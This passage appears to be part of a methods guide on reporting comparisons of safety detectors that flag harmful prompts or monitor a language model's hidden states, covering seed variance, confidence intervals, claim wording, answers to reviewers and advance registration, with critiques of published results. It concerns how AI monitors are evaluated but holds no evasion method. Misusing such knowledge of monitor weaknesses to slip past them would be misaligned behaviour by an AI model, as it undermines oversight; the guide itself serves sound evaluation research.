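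| What each seed changed | Split into training and validation data, initial weights† and data order† |
| Number of runs | Five pairs, with the same seed and split within each pair |
| Lift in each run | +0.021, +0.004, +0.017, −0.006, +0.012 |
| Mean lift | +0.0096 |
| 95% interval, training runs only | −0.004 to +0.023, paired t-interval |
| 95% interval, runs and test items | −0.007 to +0.026, from the seed, item and interaction variances |
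| Smallest lift worth having | 0.01, fixed before testing† |
| Test items | 1,000 harmful and 4,000 benign†, with no shared templates† |
| Monitored model | Example-7B, release 1.0, default chat format† |
| Another model version | Release 1.1, same probes, thresholds re-set: +0.004 (−0.012 to +0.020)† |
| Selection rule | Final checkpoint of every run; four learning rates tried for each detector on validation data† |
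| Failed runs | One candidate run crashed before scoring; restarted with the same seed† |

Reviewers need the false-positive rates on the test items to check that the lift didn't come simply from flagging more prompts.

Listing the lift for each run takes one line and lets a reader recompute the interval or try another test. Researchers should also release a file with every detector's verdict on every item. A reader can use it to count disagreements, resample the items and check whether one group of prompts accounts for the whole lift. If the prompts are too dangerous to publish, the file can give item numbers, labels and group identifiers instead, which are enough for these calculations.

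### Wording the claim

The claim should match what varied in the experiment and where the interval lies. These examples treat 1 percentage point as the smallest useful lift. The third row is the five-run example, and the others are invented.

| 95% interval, in points | Claim |
|---|---|
| +1.3 to +2.5 | On Example-7B, our training method raises the true-positive rate by 1.9 points at a 1% false-positive target. The interval covers training runs and test items and lies above our 1-point minimum. |
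| −0.6 to +0.4 | The two training methods are practically equivalent on this metric. Their true-positive rates differ by less than the 1-point margin we fixed before testing. |
| −0.7 to +2.6 | Five paired runs do not show which method detects more attacks. The estimated lift is 1.0 point, and the data rule out a loss of 1 point or more. |
| −3.0 to +2.5 | The comparison is undecided. The data are consistent with a loss or a gain large enough to matter. |

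An equivalent result can be the main finding of a paper. NeurIPS lists "Negative Results" among its contribution types for 2026.

Islam and colleagues write that, compared with ARBITER, LR-GUARD "achieves a lower FPR, indicating improved recognition of benign prompts" on XSTest, a collection of safe prompts with alarming words and harmful prompts for contrast. This claim needs rewording. The false-positive rate (FPR) is 4.0% for LR-GUARD and 4.8% for ARBITER, or 10 and 12 false alarms on 250 safe prompts. LR-GUARD also missed 9 of the 200 harmful prompts, while ARBITER missed 6. All the published rates match whole numbers of prompts, so they probably come from one run of each model.

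A difference of two false alarms is far too small to support the claim. Even if the models disagreed on only those two safe prompts, an exact McNemar test would give p = 0.5, and any further disagreements would raise the p-value. A more accurate version would be: "In one run each, LR-GUARD wrongly flagged 10 of 250 safe prompts and ARBITER flagged 12. This difference does not show which model has the lower false-positive rate."

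### Answers to common questions

If reviewers ask why the experiment used so few seeds, the authors should state the smallest lift it could reliably detect. In the five-run example, this was 0.018, so the authors should acknowledge that they could easily have missed a useful lift of 0.01. Krishnamachari recommends at least 10 seeds and considers 30 comfortable, but he writes mainly for fields where a run is often a simulation that needs little compute. One REALGUARD run takes 24 GPU-hours for the smallest model and 120 for the largest, so ten runs of the smallest use as much compute as two of the largest. Authors with limited compute could run many seeds at the small size and a few at the large one, and report the two sets separately.

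*Why did you use this test?* The authors should name the source of variation that the claim depends on. In the five-run example, they might write, "The claim is about the training method, so we treated each pair of runs as one observation. We used a paired t-interval because a Wilcoxon test with five pairs can't give a p-value below 0.0625." If the reviewer's preferred test leads to a different conclusion, the authors should report both results and say which test they chose in advance.

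Reviewers may ask whether you picked the best run, and a list of all the runs answers this better than an assurance. Liu and colleagues don't explain how they chose their representative runs. The chosen runs for the two larger REALGUARD models scored 0.11 and 0.13 points above their three-run averages, but the smallest model's chosen run scored 0.19 points below its average. They don't seem to have consistently picked the best run, but two sentences on the selection rule would have settled the question.

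*Did you pick the most favourable comparison?* Krishnamachari advises researchers to fix the test conditions before seeing any results, then report the results for every condition, including those where the method doesn't help. Liu and colleagues report in the main text of *REALGUARD* that the 3-billion-parameter model scored 94.05 on adversarial prompts, slightly above GuardReasoner's 93.97. Their appendix shows that GuardReasoner led by 2.79 points at the smallest size and 1.04 at the largest. A fair summary would include all three results.

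If the authors tested the detection lift on another version of the monitored model, they should report the lift on that version with both the old thresholds and re-set ones. If they didn't, they should name the tested version in the claim. If they expect the result to transfer to other versions, they should label that as a prediction.

### Requests that don't fit the detector

Some requests that sound reasonable don't apply to every detector. For example, a reviewer might ask for five training seeds, which makes no sense for a prompted classifier or for a logistic regression with a deterministic solver. Authors can instead run the prompted classifier repeatedly and with different prompt wordings, and retrain the logistic regression on new examples.

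LR-GUARD judges only users' prompts, so it doesn't need to be tested on another monitored model. But a reviewer could reasonably ask whether its advantage holds with a different base model, since Islam and colleagues built every version on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Reviewers sometimes ask authors to retrain a commercial baseline whose training data and code are secret. The authors can't do that, but they can limit the claim to the release they tested. If a paper evaluates only one released detector, the reviewer should ask for a confidence interval over test items, not for results from multiple training seeds.

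In each case, the authors should explain why the request doesn't apply and offer the test that addresses the same worry.

### What advance registration adds and costs

Researchers can register a prediction by recording it, with a date, before they see the result. Shire and Kim did this in their study of probes and model updates. Their registry has 137 entries, of which 107 state a prediction and 30 only describe an analysis or record its outcome.

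| Verdict | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Held | 69 |
| Failed | 24 |
| Not supported | 5 |
| Refuted | 3 |
| Withdrawn, undefined or inconclusive | 6 |

Reporting failed predictions as well as successful ones shows readers how the predictions went wrong. Shire and Kim later judged that at least 16 of their 24 failed predictions had overestimated the effect. For example, they predicted that one way of mapping the updated model's hidden states back to the old model's would make the false-positive rate worse than no repair in at least four of seven updates, but it didn't in any of them.

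Registration also makes some of the successes more convincing. Before any scores existed for their second group of updates, Shire and Kim predicted that changes in the mean and spread of the scores would explain the new false-positive rates in at least 80% of cases. The explanation held in 90% of cases, which is better evidence than if they had fitted it afterwards.

However, the number of successful predictions is a poor measure of a study's quality. Shire and Kim classify 17 of the 69 successes as mathematical identities or checks on their own procedures. Without such entries, 52 of 86 predictions held. One successful prediction covered 432 cases, but in 288 of them the predicted and measured values had to match by construction. In 81% of the other 144, the values were close enough to count.

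Registration also doesn't protect unregistered results. Shire and Kim classified the thresholds in their 18 main cases as broken or sound only after all the scores existed, and they label the resulting counts as descriptive.

The plan can also create extra work. Shire and Kim had set a strict limit on how much hidden states could differ between two types of GPU. The measured differences exceeded it, so their rule required them to recompute some hidden states and repeat three analyses. None of the registered verdicts changed. Shire and Kim also had to keep track of revised results, since 33 registry entries point to records that were later replaced.

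Reviewers can't fully check when Shire and Kim recorded their predictions, because they used a private repository instead of a public registry, though they offer its server log on request. Of the 88 predictions behind claims in the paper, 83 have a recorded date before the result and two do not. The other three can't be checked because their entries list no result file.

A comparison of two detectors needs a much shorter plan. One page can state the main metric, the threshold rule, the smallest lift worth having, the number of runs and test items, the interval method and the rule for failed runs. Authors can still explore the data afterwards if they label those results as exploratory. If they deposit the plan in a public registry before the main runs, reviewers can check its date.
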